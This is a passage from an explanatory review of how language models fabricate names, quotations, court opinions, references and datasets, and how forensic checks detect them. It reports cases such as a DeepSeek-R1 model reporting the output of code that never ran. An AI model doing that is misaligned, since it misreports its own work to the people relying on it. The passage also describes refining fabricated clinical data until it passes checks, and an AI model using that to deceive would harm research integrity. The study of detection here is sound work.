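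On ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, the researchers counted pages that combined surnames from their list, such as Vasquez and Thorne, and pages that paired ordinary surnames of similar origin, such as Ramirez and Fletcher. The ordinary pairs appeared on 2 to 11 pages a month from 2024 to 2026, while the count for the recurring surnames rose to 62 in April 2026. Counts for all six surnames began to rise in December 2025, regardless of which company's model tended to produce them. The researchers suggest that several producers of fake papers started using such names at about the same time.

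Default names can also make a false statement seem more credible. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes a rumor about Alex Pretti, whom U.S. Border Patrol agents killed in January 2026. According to the rumor, which cited "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez", Pretti had lost a nursing job for misconduct. The fact-checking site Snopes found no such person as Vasquez.

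### Quotations from people who do not exist

The evidence on invented quotations consists of individual cases and includes no measured comparison between a speaker's genuine and invented remarks. Somebody recognized each of these quotations as invented, so they may be less convincing than the ones nobody has caught.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in June 2026 that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published another story that quoted "Executive Director Jared Cohen", who was also invented.

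News stories about technology often quote an outside advocate by name, title and organization, and these quotations include all three. The organization is real and has an executive director. Sarah Chen is one of the recurring names that Brzozowski and Chung tracked, and it had a 13 percent share in Claude Haiku 4.5's answers about one person, but the name is too common for the match to prove anything. EFF never learned how the site produced its articles, so a language model is only the most likely explanation.

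The experts fit some stories better than others. Techdirt's republished version of EFF's post links to an article about police use of Flock surveillance cameras, a subject on which a reporter might well call EFF. It also links to one about an Alabama family whose son is missing in Japan and another about a hobbyist's 3D model of a game character. A reporter would have little reason to ask a digital rights group about either.

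In September 2025, EFF published the text of some earlier fabricated quotations. In one, the *Arabian Post* quoted a privacy advocate called Linh Nguyen, whom nobody at EFF remembers. Nguyen supposedly said that neighborhood policing by crowdsourcing "walks a thin line—useful in forcing transparency, but also vulnerable to misidentification". The remark gives one advantage and then one danger, as expert quotations in news stories often do. The article attributes it to "a discussion on digital civil rights" but gives no date or venue that a reader could check.

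In June 2025 the technology site WinBuzzer published two other fabricated quotations from real EFF staff, one attributed to Eva Galperin, EFF's director of cybersecurity, and one to her colleague Corynne McSherry. Both contained the phrase "get-out-of-jail-free card", and both came with links to articles that neither woman had written. The site's editor blamed AI tools used for research and citations. The shared phrase suggests that the tool had learned how digital rights advocates tend to talk and wrote in that style regardless of whom it was quoting.

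An advocate's opinions can often be predicted from their organization, but a model can also get these wrong. In September 2025 the site WebProNews attributed a statement to McSherry, supposedly from an article in *The Verge*. EFF could find no such article, and the statement contradicted its position. This is a failure of joint consistency that only a reader who knows EFF's views would notice.

### The quotations in Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter

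Peter Vandermeersch once edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and later ran the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis. In 2025 he began a newsletter about journalism, where he called for high standards in the use of AI. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* that an NRC investigation found "dozens" of fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 articles.

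In one fabricated quotation, Emily Bell, a journalism professor at Columbia University, says that "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) reports that Bell told NRC she hoped she hadn't said it, "because it makes me sound like an idiot". The attribution was a sensible guess because Vandermeersch was writing about Journalism 2050, an issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review*, and Bell cohosts the podcast of the same name.

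The sentence has the rhythm of a conference speech, with a frontier, a contrast and a repeated adjective. Mozo Quesada and colleagues list the contrast "It's not X, it's Y" among the constructions that language models use far more than people do. But *The Irish Times* notes that media executives talked this way long before chatbots. When Vandermeersch apologized, one reader suspected AI had written that too, partly because of the line "That was not just careless—it was wrong." Readers can't tell from the rhythm alone who wrote either sentence.

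It is also unclear how many of the quotations a model invented outright. In *I am admitting my mistake* (2026), Vandermeersch says he worked from summaries by ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's notebook tool, and presented as direct quotations what should have been paraphrases. He adds that some quotations reflected his own interpretation of people's words, and he calls the quotations that models produce "irresistible". Bell disputes this account in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), arguing that there was nothing to paraphrase. The newsletter quoted eight people as being from the Journalism 2050 issue, but Bell writes that none of them appeared in it.

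*The New York Times* made a similar mistake when it printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him, according to Charlotte Tobitt of the trade publication *Press Gazette*. Such a quotation can state the speaker's opinion accurately in invented words, so a reader who knows the speaker's politics has no reason to doubt it.

Professional editing doesn't reliably catch such quotations. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes a book that went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes but still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up. The Norwegian online newspaper Nettavisen published an invented quotation attributed to Anja Bakken Riise, a former leader of an environmental organization. The country's press council ruled against the paper, as Journalisten's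 *Norsk tidning fälls för AI-genererat citat* reported in November 2026.

### The invented court opinions in *Mata v. Avianca*

In the best-known early case, ChatGPT fabricated whole court opinions. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that the suit came too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers filed a brief citing several court decisions supplied by ChatGPT. When the court couldn't find them, the lawyers submitted what they presented as the text of the opinions. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them $5,000 and described the flaws in the cases in detail.

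One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, cited as 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The citation follows the standard American form, which gives the volume, series and page of the printed reports, then the court and year. Volume 925 does contain decisions from 2019, but page 1339 falls inside *J.D. v. Azar*, a real decision by a different court. The docket number, 18-13694, also had the correct form but belonged to an unrelated case. These errors resemble the working PubMed identifiers that lead to the wrong paper.

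The opinion listed three real federal judges as its panel. Two sat on the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court in the citation, and the third sat on the Fifth. Judges sometimes sit with another court, so this mix would not have looked impossible. The opinion also held that bankruptcy proceedings had paused the treaty's deadline, which was the ruling Mata's lawyers needed.

The resemblance was weakest in the reasoning. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish" and found the account of the earlier proceedings close to nonsensical. Each paragraph sounds like a court wrote it, but the opinion starts as a claim over a passenger's death and turns, without explanation, into another passenger's complaint about an overbooked flight. A lawyer who checked only the citation's form would have missed this, but could have noticed it by reading the whole opinion, without looking anything up.

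## Do invented numbers follow the statistics of real numbers?

Invented numbers are easier to check than invented names or quotations, because statisticians know how many kinds of real measurements behave. One well-known regularity concerns first digits. *Benford's law* gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30.1 percent of numbers should therefore begin with 1, and only 4.6 percent with 9. Steady growth produces this pattern. A town growing by 10 percent a year takes about 24 years to go from 1,000 to 10,000 inhabitants. Its population begins with a 1 for the first 7.3 of those years, or 30 percent of the time, and with a 9 for only the last 1.1 years.

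Benford's law works best for data that span several orders of magnitude. The physicist Frank Benford tested it on 20,229 values, including river lengths and population sizes (Crone and Green, 2025, *Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for catching fabricated data in psychology). The law fails when the values have narrow limits (Bradshaw and Payne, 2021, *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*). Nearly every adult is between 100 and 199 centimeters tall, so nearly every height begins with a 1. A convincing column of invented heights should therefore break the law in the same way as a real one.

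### Small digits in wrong answers

Web text contains many prices, populations and measurements, so small digits should appear more often than large ones in the data used to train a model. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) counted the digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text for the OLMo models and found frequencies close to Benford's law. They then tested whether models are also biased toward small digits.

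Their test has seven tasks: addition and subtraction, multiplication, division, evaluating a function, finding a root to the nearest whole number, solving a linear equation and continuing a sequence. Each task has more than 1,000 questions. The researchers chose the questions so that each digit from 0 to 9 made up 10 percent of the digits in the correct answers, counting every position, not only the first. The six open models they tested used small digits too often, especially 1, and Mistral 7B wrote far too few 8s and 9s.

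The skew was stronger when Shao and colleagues looked only at the first digit in each wrong answer that differed from the correct one. In Mistral 7B, these digits closely followed Benford's law. A learned preference could explain this, but so could the arithmetic itself. A slip early in a problem leads to a different final number, and the results of multiplication and division tend to follow Benford's law no matter who calculates them.

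The researchers used the *logit lens* to find where the preference arises. This method converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. Small digits gained most of their advantage in the final layers. Each layer contains an attention mechanism and a *feed-forward network*, which processes each token's hidden state separately. In the late layers, the digit preferences matched the feed-forward networks' output much more closely than the attention mechanisms' output.

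A feed-forward network consists of many units called neurons, each of which makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. Shao and colleagues scored every neuron by how highly it ranked each digit among all possible tokens. Across the whole model, these scores correlated at 0.949 with the digits' frequencies in the training text. But with at most ten digits to compare, almost any scores that declined steadily from small digits to large ones would correlate highly with those frequencies.

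They then switched off the 0.01 percent of neurons that most favored the digit 1, only while the model was writing digits. The digit became less common in all 16 combinations of four models and four tasks. When Mistral 7B calculated roots, for example, the share of 1s fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percent. Accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in either direction. On linear equations, switching off the neurons corrected 5.05 percent of Qwen2.5 7B's answers but raised its accuracy by only 0.68 points, so it must also have made about 4.4 percent of the answers wrong. These neurons clearly affect how often a model writes 1, but the test is weak evidence that they cause many of its mistakes. The researchers also don't claim that the training text causes the preference, because showing that would require training models on altered text.

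All of these are errors in arithmetic, where each question has a correct answer. An invented measurement has no correct value, so the experiment doesn't show whether the right share of lengths would start with a 1 if a model made up the lengths of a hundred rivers.

### Numbers that a model writes itself

A chatbot can produce a table of data in two ways, which fail differently. It can write each number as text, token by token, just as it writes a reference. Or it can write and run a short program that picks the values with a conventional random number generator.

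Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested the first method on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked for random numbers from 15 standard distributions, such as the bell-shaped normal distribution. Each model wrote 1,000 numbers in a single response, and one number in response to each of 1,000 separate requests. They used a statistical test to check whether the numbers fit the requested distribution. With a single response, the median model passed for one of the 15 distributions and the best model for six. With separate requests, 10 of the 11 models passed for none.

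In a single response, a model can take into account the numbers it has already written and fill in gaps. It can't do this across separate requests, so the same bias recurs every time, and asking more often doesn't average it out. However, with 1,000 numbers the test detects even small deviations, so a reader might see nothing odd in a set that failed.

Models also favor certain numbers. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for a random number between 1 and 5, 10 or 100, and they often gave the same few answers. The test made 75,600 requests across seven languages and six temperature settings. One of the models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. In more than 60 percent of cases, its reasoning included a plan to call a Python function for random numbers. The model could not run code, but in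 many of these cases it reported a result anyway, fabricating the output of a program that never ran.

Coronado-Blázquez attributes the favorites to human habits in the training text. This explanation fits cross-entropy training, which pushes a model to match that text. When people name a "random" number, they usually pick one that comes to mind, so the model will reproduce their favorites instead of an even spread.

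Giving a model a procedure helps with some distributions. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), the prompt included an algorithm for generating random numbers and a starting value. Strong models then sampled well from a uniform distribution, in which every value is equally likely. But even Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled with the normal distribution, where generating each value typically takes two random numbers. Computing the second random number required multiplying very large numbers, which the models got wrong.

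### Simulated survey answers

Researchers have also asked models to fill in questionnaires as particular people would. The answers are openly presented as simulations, but they show how numbers written by a model vary between invented people and between questions.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their work. They gave 37 models the profiles of real respondents and had the models complete the same questionnaire. The models' answers varied too little within a questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points compared with 1.19 for the human respondents.

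The relationships between the models' answers mostly ran in the right direction but were too tidy. Psychologists look for chains in which one attitude influences another through a third. For example, welcoming change may make people more engaged and therefore better at their jobs. The models' answers appeared to confirm four of the seven chains that the human answers did not support.

The researchers combined several such comparisons into a score for overall similarity to the human data. The best model scored 0.81, while the real answers of the people it was imitating scored 0.89. A statistical program with no language model scored 0.82 by copying how other respondents' answers were distributed and correlated. A simple classifier could tell the models' answers from human ones with a median AUROC of 0.99. Neither telling the models to avoid the known biases nor showing them examples of real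 people's answers closed the gap.

Other studies support this. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews earlier work in which simulated respondents varied too little and failed to reproduce the correlations between answers, even after fine-tuning. It also cites a finding that models describe the spread of opinion in a group better than they reproduce it when they answer as members of the group. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 19 experiments in which models imitated specific people using detailed information about them. The correlation between each person's real and simulated answers averaged only about 0.2.

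### The fake clinical trial of 2023

In 2023, Italian ophthalmologists created the best-known invented dataset using GPT-4 and its data analysis feature, which could run code. They fabricated a trial of two types of corneal transplant for keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea. The fake data showed that one operation worked better, but a real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both up to two years after surgery, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024).

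The biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, who examined the dataset at the request of the journal *Nature*, found three main problems. Some patients had names that didn't fit their recorded sex. Too many ages ended in 7 or 8, although each final digit should be about equally common in a group with a wide range of ages. And patients' eye measurements before surgery didn't correlate with those afterwards.

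The epidemiological researcher M. Wjst found other flaws in the dataset, described in a blog post called *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* It had no missing values, which is very unusual for a clinical study, and it placed planned operations on weekends. Many patients were exactly 17 years old, which would account for part of the excess of ages ending in 7. A program may have raised every age below 17 to 17, but this is only a guess. Much of the rest looked right to Wjst. Apart from age, the measurements had smooth bell-shaped distributions, and the complications suited the type of surgery.

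Wjst also disagreed with one of the earlier criticisms and did not expect a strong correlation between vision before and after the operation. A transplant replaces the damaged cornea, so vision beforehand may be a poor predictor of vision afterward. A real dataset from the same kind of surgery would settle the question, but Wjst had none.

Wilkinson told the trade outlet Medical Device Network that every GPT-made dataset examined up to then would fail "even modest scrutiny" (Hanson, *AI’s data fakery is ‘scary’, but the problem is already huge*). Andrea Taloni, one of the ophthalmologists, replied in effect that the dataset had come from one simple prompt, and that a determined fabricator would keep correcting it.

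### A second round of forensic checks

Taloni's group, with Wjst as a new coauthor, then tested how much difference corrections make. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025), they had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. They found flaws in 103 of 304 checks (34 percent). The table shows the 62 flaws they singled out.

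| Flaw | Number | Kind of resemblance that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Name does not fit the patient's sex | 12 | Joint |
| Very weak correlation between measurements | 12 | Joint |
| Miscalculated age | 9 | Joint |
| First visit on a weekend | 12 | Marginal |
| Repeating patterns in last digits | 7 | Marginal |
| Suspicious shape of a distribution | 6 | Marginal |
| Uneven values where an even spread would be normal | 4 | Marginal |

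Both kinds of resemblance failed, but we can't tell from the counts which fails more often without knowing how many checks of each kind there were. A program that draws each column separately produces weak correlations like these, which were all below 0.1. With 300 patients, for instance, two unrelated measurements will usually have a correlation between −0.11 and 0.11.

The researchers then gave a customized version of GPT more detailed instructions based on these results, and it produced 12 refined datasets. This time they found 14 flaws in 304 checks, or 4.6 percent. Four datasets passed as authentic, but others still had problems such as suspicious distributions.

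A failure rate of 4.6 percent may be no higher than that of genuine data. If every check were a significance test at the 5 percent level, real datasets would fail about 15 of the 304 checks by chance. This comparison is rough because some of the checks were of other types. The refined datasets also had an advantage, because the people who wrote the instructions knew which checks would follow. Passing the checks means avoiding the listed flaws, which is easier than matching real patients in every respect.

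### Surgical data compared with a real database

In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) compared invented data directly with real data from 6,166 surgical patients at Seoul National University Hospital. They twice asked GPT-4o to generate data for the same number of patients. The first prompt described only the 13 columns. The second also gave the real averages, standard deviations, ranges and percentages.

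| | Real patients | Descriptions only | With real statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfusion during surgery | 5.3% | 50.2% | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 10.4% | 49.9% | 10.5% |
| High blood pressure | 31.3% | 49.1% | 30.8% |
| Mean length of operation | 2.3 hours | 6.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Mean height | 162.5 cm | 174.5 cm | 162.4 cm |
| Mean weight | 61.8 kg | 97.4 kg | 61.7 kg |
| Mean body mass index (BMI) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 23.6 |

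In the first dataset, every value was possible and perfectly formatted, but the categories were almost equally common. Half the patients had diabetes, and about a fifth were in the class anesthesiologists use for patients who are unlikely to survive without the operation. The real data had nobody in that class.

The other columns seem to have been spread evenly too. Heights ran from 150 to 199 centimeters, with a mean of 174.5, exactly the midpoint. The means for age, weight, length of operation and length of stay are also at or very near the middle of their ranges. Barr and colleagues don't say whether GPT-4o ran code, but this pattern suggests that it did, because a program that picks from a list or a range gives every option the same chance by default.

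Height and weight in the first dataset also seem to have been drawn independently. The lowest BMI, 11.4, is that of someone with the greatest height in the data, 199 centimeters, and the lowest weight, 45 kilograms. The highest BMI, 66.2, is that of someone with the smallest height, 150 centimeters, and the highest weight, 149 kilograms.

When the prompt included the real statistics, 12 of the 13 columns GPT-4o generated did not differ significantly from the real ones. One of the 12 was only the patient's number in the list, and the test for the numerical columns compared only their averages. The column that did differ was BMI, which GPT-4o had to calculate from height and weight. It did the calculation correctly, so the problem is probably in how the heights and weights were paired.

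Barr and colleagues did not test correlations, but their published figures allow a rough check. Let w be the standard deviation of weight divided by its mean, h the same ratio for height, and ρ the correlation between height and weight. Then, approximately,

(standard deviation of BMI / mean BMI)² ≈ w² + 4h² − 4ρwh

In the second dataset, w is about 0.185 and h about 0.052. If height and weight were independent, ρ would be zero and BMI would have a standard deviation of about 5.0. The dataset's confidence intervals imply about 5.2. For the real patients, the intervals imply only 3.6, which corresponds to a correlation of a little under 0.6, since taller people tend to weigh more. Independence would also give an average BMI of 23.6, the same as the dataset's. GPT-4o therefore appears to have matched height and weight separately but lost the relationship between them, as in the shuffled bibliography.

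*FASTGEN* (2025) reports a similar limit for a system in which a model writes a program to generate each column. The generated data fell short of the real data mainly because the column descriptions contained too little information.

### Measurements that agree too well

Code can also make the numbers fit each other too closely. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, had a model write programs to simulate measurements on a short-circuited circuit with diodes, then ran the real experiment. In the real measurements, resistance typically differed by about 0.006 ohms from the value implied by voltage and current, because the instruments measured voltage and current separately and each reading had its own noise. In the simulated data the difference was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, no more than a computer's rounding error, evidently because the program had calculated one quantity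 from the others.

A detailed description of the experiment didn't fix this, and the resulting data covered the wrong range of voltages. Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models can't generate valid data for experiments unlike those in their training text, but they tested only one circuit, which is too little evidence for such a broad claim.

Frolov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, got convincing results from ChatGPT for several well-known experiments on quantum devices. The underlying physics follows textbook equations, so the model could calculate a plausible signal and add noise without having seen much real data. Over longer series, ChatGPT had trouble keeping details consistent, whereas a real device has its own pattern of peaks and irregularities that persists from one measurement to the next. A typical paper shows only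 5 to 10 datasets out of hundreds or thousands, so Frolov and Kravchenko recommend publishing the rest.

### How people invent numbers

People who fabricate data make some of the same mistakes. The social psychologist Diederik Stapel, who invented data for 55 publications, left duplicated rows in his datasets. In a paper by Lawrence Sanna, another psychologist, the standard deviations varied too little, as the models' survey answers did. They were almost identical across groups, even though the averages differed. The data analyst Uri Simonsohn simulated the studies 100,000 times and found standard deviations this similar in only 0.015 percent of the runs.

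People also find it hard to invent relationships between variables. Crone and Green describe an experiment in which participants made up data for the Stroop task, where people name the color a word is printed in while the word may spell a different color. The researchers compared four correlations in each invented dataset with those in genuine studies. The correlations varied far more across the invented datasets than across the genuine ones, so some fabricators made the relationships too strong and others too weak.

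The evidence on first digits is mixed. In early studies, Benford's law could detect numbers that participants invented to represent something, such as the results of a statistical analysis, but not meaningless numbers they made up. Using the law also requires at least 250 observations and a wide range of values, which psychological data rarely provide.

Other invented numbers are arithmetically impossible. If 25 people rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, their average can be 6.96 or 7.00 but never 6.98. A person who makes up an average can easily miss this, but a program that calculates the average from invented ratings will always give a possible value. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) notes that such checks were not designed for papers written entirely by a language model.

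Bradshaw and Payne's experiment separates the two kinds of resemblance more clearly, although it involved no language model. They started with the number of copies of each gene in 100 tumor samples and fabricated more samples in several ways. One method picked a real value for each gene at random, which preserved each gene's distribution but lost the correlations between genes. Another used a program for filling in missing data and kept the correlations. For one pair of neighboring genes, the correlation was 1.0 in the real data and 0.97 in the fabricated data.

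The fakes that kept the correlations were the easiest to detect, because the method used to make them left other traces. Four of the five classifiers identified every one of them. For the fakes that lost the correlations, the best classifier was 74 percent accurate, compared with 67 percent for calling every sample real. When the classifiers used digit frequencies instead of the values themselves, they detected the fakes with 82 to 100 percent accuracy.

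### Which properties models reproduce

| Property | Numbers written as text | Numbers that seem to come from code |
|---|---|---|
| Range of values | Usually plausible | Usually plausible |
| Shape and spread of one column | Too narrow, with favorite values | Good if the prompt supplies the statistics, otherwise often too even |
| Exact relationships, such as BMI | Prone to arithmetic errors | Usually correct, sometimes more exact than real measurements |
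| Loose relationships, such as height and weight | Right direction in surveys, but too tidy | Often missing |

The code column describes what models do by default. The refined eye datasets show that detailed instructions can remove many of these faults. The difference in the last row comes from how the numbers are generated. A model that fills in a questionnaire as text can fit each answer to the ones before it. A random number generator links two columns only if the program specifies the link, even when the model that wrote the program could easily generate text explaining that tall people tend to weigh more.

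## Can a fabrication be detected from its appearance?

Forensic checks exposed invented patients because their data, such as the last digits of their ages, differed from real patients' data in some measurable way. A mathematical limit applies to every such check, whether a person or a program does it.

### The best possible accuracy

Imagine a pile with equal numbers of real and fabricated references. A detector observes some feature x of each one, such as the number of authors. Let p(x) be the share of real references with that value and q(x) the share of fabricated ones. Among the references with a given value, the detector does best by choosing whichever group is larger. No rule based on the same feature can have a higher accuracy than

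½ Σ max(p(x), q(x)) = (1 + TV) / 2

Here TV is the *total variation distance*, ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no value in common. The table gives an example with made-up shares.

| Number of authors | Real references | Fabricated references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Two or three | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
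| Four or more | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, so TV is 0.2 and the best possible accuracy is 60 percent. The best rule accepts references with four or more authors and rejects the rest. It correctly classifies 40 percent of the real references and 80 percent of the fabricated ones.

The limit on a detector's accuracy depends on what it observes. Suppose the real records are journal articles from 2019 and workshop papers from 2022, in equal numbers, while a model produces all four combinations of venue and year equally often. The TV between real and fabricated records is 0 for the year alone and 0 for the venue alone, so a detector that checks each field separately can only guess. The TV for the two fields together is 0.5, so a detector that checks whether they fit together can be right at most 75 percent of the time.

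Fabrications are also easier to detect when many records come from the same source. In the example with authors, suppose a list of 20 references is either entirely real or entirely fabricated. A detector that only counts the references with four or more authors would be right about 84 percent of the time. This seldom helps with published papers, because a typical affected paper has one or two fabrications among dozens of genuine references.

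A model that reproduced the joint distribution exactly would have a total variation distance of 0, and no detector could do better than a coin toss. The theorem on calibrated models relies on a similar regularity assumption, that nothing about an unseen statement indicates whether it is true. Real models don't match the distribution exactly, so how well a detector can do depends on how much they differ from it.

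### When fabrications are rare

In most published bibliographies, nearly every reference is real. If 1 percent are fabricated, a detector that labels every reference real is 99 percent accurate but catches no fabrications, so overall accuracy is not a useful measure.

Suppose a test flags 90 percent of fabricated references (its *sensitivity*) and clears 95 percent of real ones (its *specificity*). If 100 of 10,000 references are fabricated, the test flags 90 of those 100, along with 5 percent of the 9,900 real ones, or 495. Only 90 of its 585 flags are correct, or about 15 percent.

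The same test would do well on text straight from a chatbot. If half the references are fabricated, as they were on average when Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references, about 95 percent of those it flags are fabricated. If only 0.27 percent are fabricated, as estimated for PubMed Central in August 2025, fewer than 5 percent of those it flags are. So a tool that performs well on model output can still flag mostly innocent authors when a journal applies it to submissions.

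If 1 percent of references are fabricated, there are 99 real references for each fabricated one. A feature then makes a reference more likely to be fabricated than real only if it is more than 99 times as common among fabricated references as among real ones. An author called "Firstname Lastname" easily meets this requirement, but a pair of common English names, like Alex Brown and James Wilson, probably doesn't.

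### Classifiers that read only the reference

Naser trained classifiers to recognize unverified references from their text alone, using the 69,557 references from the test of ten models. The 27 features included title length, number of authors, year and the form of the DOI. The best classifier, which combined many small decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.876 and an accuracy of 79 percent. Labeling every reference real would have been 58 percent accurate. The most useful single feature, the year, had an AUROC of only 0.62, so the classifier depended on combining weak clues.

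Naser also trained the classifier on references from nine models and tested it on references from the tenth. The AUROC averaged 0.834 and ranged from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o mini. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote a reference therefore can't be sure how well such a classifier will work.

Some clues may suggest fabrication in one setting and authenticity in another. In Naser's data, "et al." appeared in 5 percent of the unverified references and 22 percent of the verified ones. In the earlier experiment with GPT-4o, "et al." was more common in the fabricated references. Naser asked for all authors' names in the prompts, which could explain the difference.

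A more serious problem is that many of the labels may be wrong. Naser's program gave each reference up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and labeled it as hallucinated if it scored below 80. Of the references labeled as hallucinated, 58 percent scored between 65 and 79. A language model with web search checked 75 of these and classified 71 as real. It also classified 8 of 75 lower-scoring references as real. If those samples are representative, roughly 60 percent of the references labeled as hallucinated refer to papers that exist.

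The classifier therefore mostly learned to separate clean references from garbled ones. Some of its features, such as a missing year, also lower the matching score directly, which makes the label easier to predict. Naser proposes using the classifier as a first filter before lookup and estimates that it would save 40 to 60 percent of external searches. That is a reasonable use, but the AUROC of 0.876 doesn't measure how well the classifier detects references to papers that don't exist.

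### Recognizing which papers a model chooses

Mobini and colleagues reached an accuracy of 93 percent on a different task, distinguishing citation networks built from real reference lists from those built from GPT-4o's suggestions. They reused the 10,000 papers and suggested references from the experiment by Algaba and colleagues, and built both kinds of network for every paper. Each network contained the paper and its references, with links wherever one cited another. They trained classifiers to tell the networks apart, then repeated the work with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

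| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the network, such as how densely the references cite one another | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Meaning of the titles, added up over the list | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Meaning of the titles combined with the links | about 0.93 | about 0.94 |

The classifiers received the titles as *embeddings*, numerical vectors that represent meaning. In the last row, a *graph neural network* passed information along the links, so each paper's vector also reflected its neighbors. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with random numbers, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, so the signal came from what the titles were about.

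The suggested lists have a realistic structure. Mobini and colleagues made a third set of networks by assigning each paper random references from its own field, and the structural features separated these random networks from the real lists with 0.90 accuracy.

If a classifier has accuracy a, TV must be at least 2a − 1, by the formula for the best possible accuracy. TV is therefore at least 0.22 for structure and at least 0.86 for titles and links together. The TV for structure could be much higher than 0.22, because a better classifier might find differences that these ones missed.

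The experiment tests which papers a model selects, not how well anyone can detect invented references. The networks appear to contain only real papers. Their links came from a database of published papers, so an invented paper would have no citations to record. The researchers matched GPT-4o's suggestions to that database, dropped 779 papers for which it had suggested no existing work, and shortened the real reference lists to the same length. A researcher could ask GPT-4o for suggestions, confirm that every one exists, and still produce a list that the classifier attributes to a model.

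The differences in selection are partly the same across models. Graph neural networks trained on GPT-4o's lists recognized Claude's with 68 to 80 percent accuracy. But each classifier labels a whole list, so it can't identify a single bad reference in an otherwise careful bibliography.

### Language models and reviewers as judges

Xu and colleagues also asked their 13 models to judge references. Each model saw 100 entries taken from published papers, one at a time, and had to decide whether the title, authors, year and venue together described a real publication. Half of the entries did. The models' average accuracy was 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

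Scores ranged from 27 percent, for Claude Sonnet 4, to 56 percent, for ERNIE 4.5. ERNIE 4.5 rejected all 50 invalid entries but also 44 of the 50 valid ones, so only 53 percent of its rejections were right.

With 100 entries, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent. Eight of the 13 models scored below that range, so something about the task seems to have biased them toward wrong answers. The selection of entries may be responsible. Some invalid references in published papers are slightly wrong versions of famous ones, such as the AugMix paper, and a model could easily classify those as valid. The valid entries would have been unusually obscure or badly formatted if they came from references that the checking program had flagged and people later confirmed. All 13 models were tested on the same 100 entries, so an odd selection would have affected every score. The result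 is a good reason not to trust a chatbot's verdict, but 38 percent is a poor estimate of how often such verdicts are right.

Models do better when they look the references up. Ali and Elawady took 100 references from student dissertations and planted 20 fabrications among them, half wholly invented and half with altered fields. They told two chatbots to search Crossref, Google Scholar and other indexes for each title. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all 10 invented references, and Gemini Flash 3.5 caught 9, missing one whose title closely resembled a real one. The instructions and models differed from those in the earlier test, so searching may not explain all of the improvement. With only 10 invented references, a detector that catches 74 percent of inventions would still catch all of them about once in 20 attempts. Ali and Elawady also give no figure for false alarms among the 80 genuine references,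 and false alarms matter more than sensitivity when fabrications are rare.

Human reviewers mostly don't try to detect fabricated references. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers and received 94 usable responses, 30 from people who answered as reviewers. Of those 30, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. With so few reviewers, the true share who don't check thoroughly could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. The respondents also chose to take part and described their own habits, so they may have made themselves sound more careful than they are.

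The 24 reviewers who never suspected anything may have missed convincing fabrications, or they may have seen none, since fabrications are rare. The survey didn't test whether reviewers could tell real references from invented ones, so it can't show which explanation applies.

### Asking the model again

A fabricated reference can look perfect, but its details can change when the model has to supply them again. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build a detector in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They had six models generate 1,000 computer science titles each, and counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact words found nothing. By this measure, GPT-4 did best, with 46.8 percent of its titles invented.

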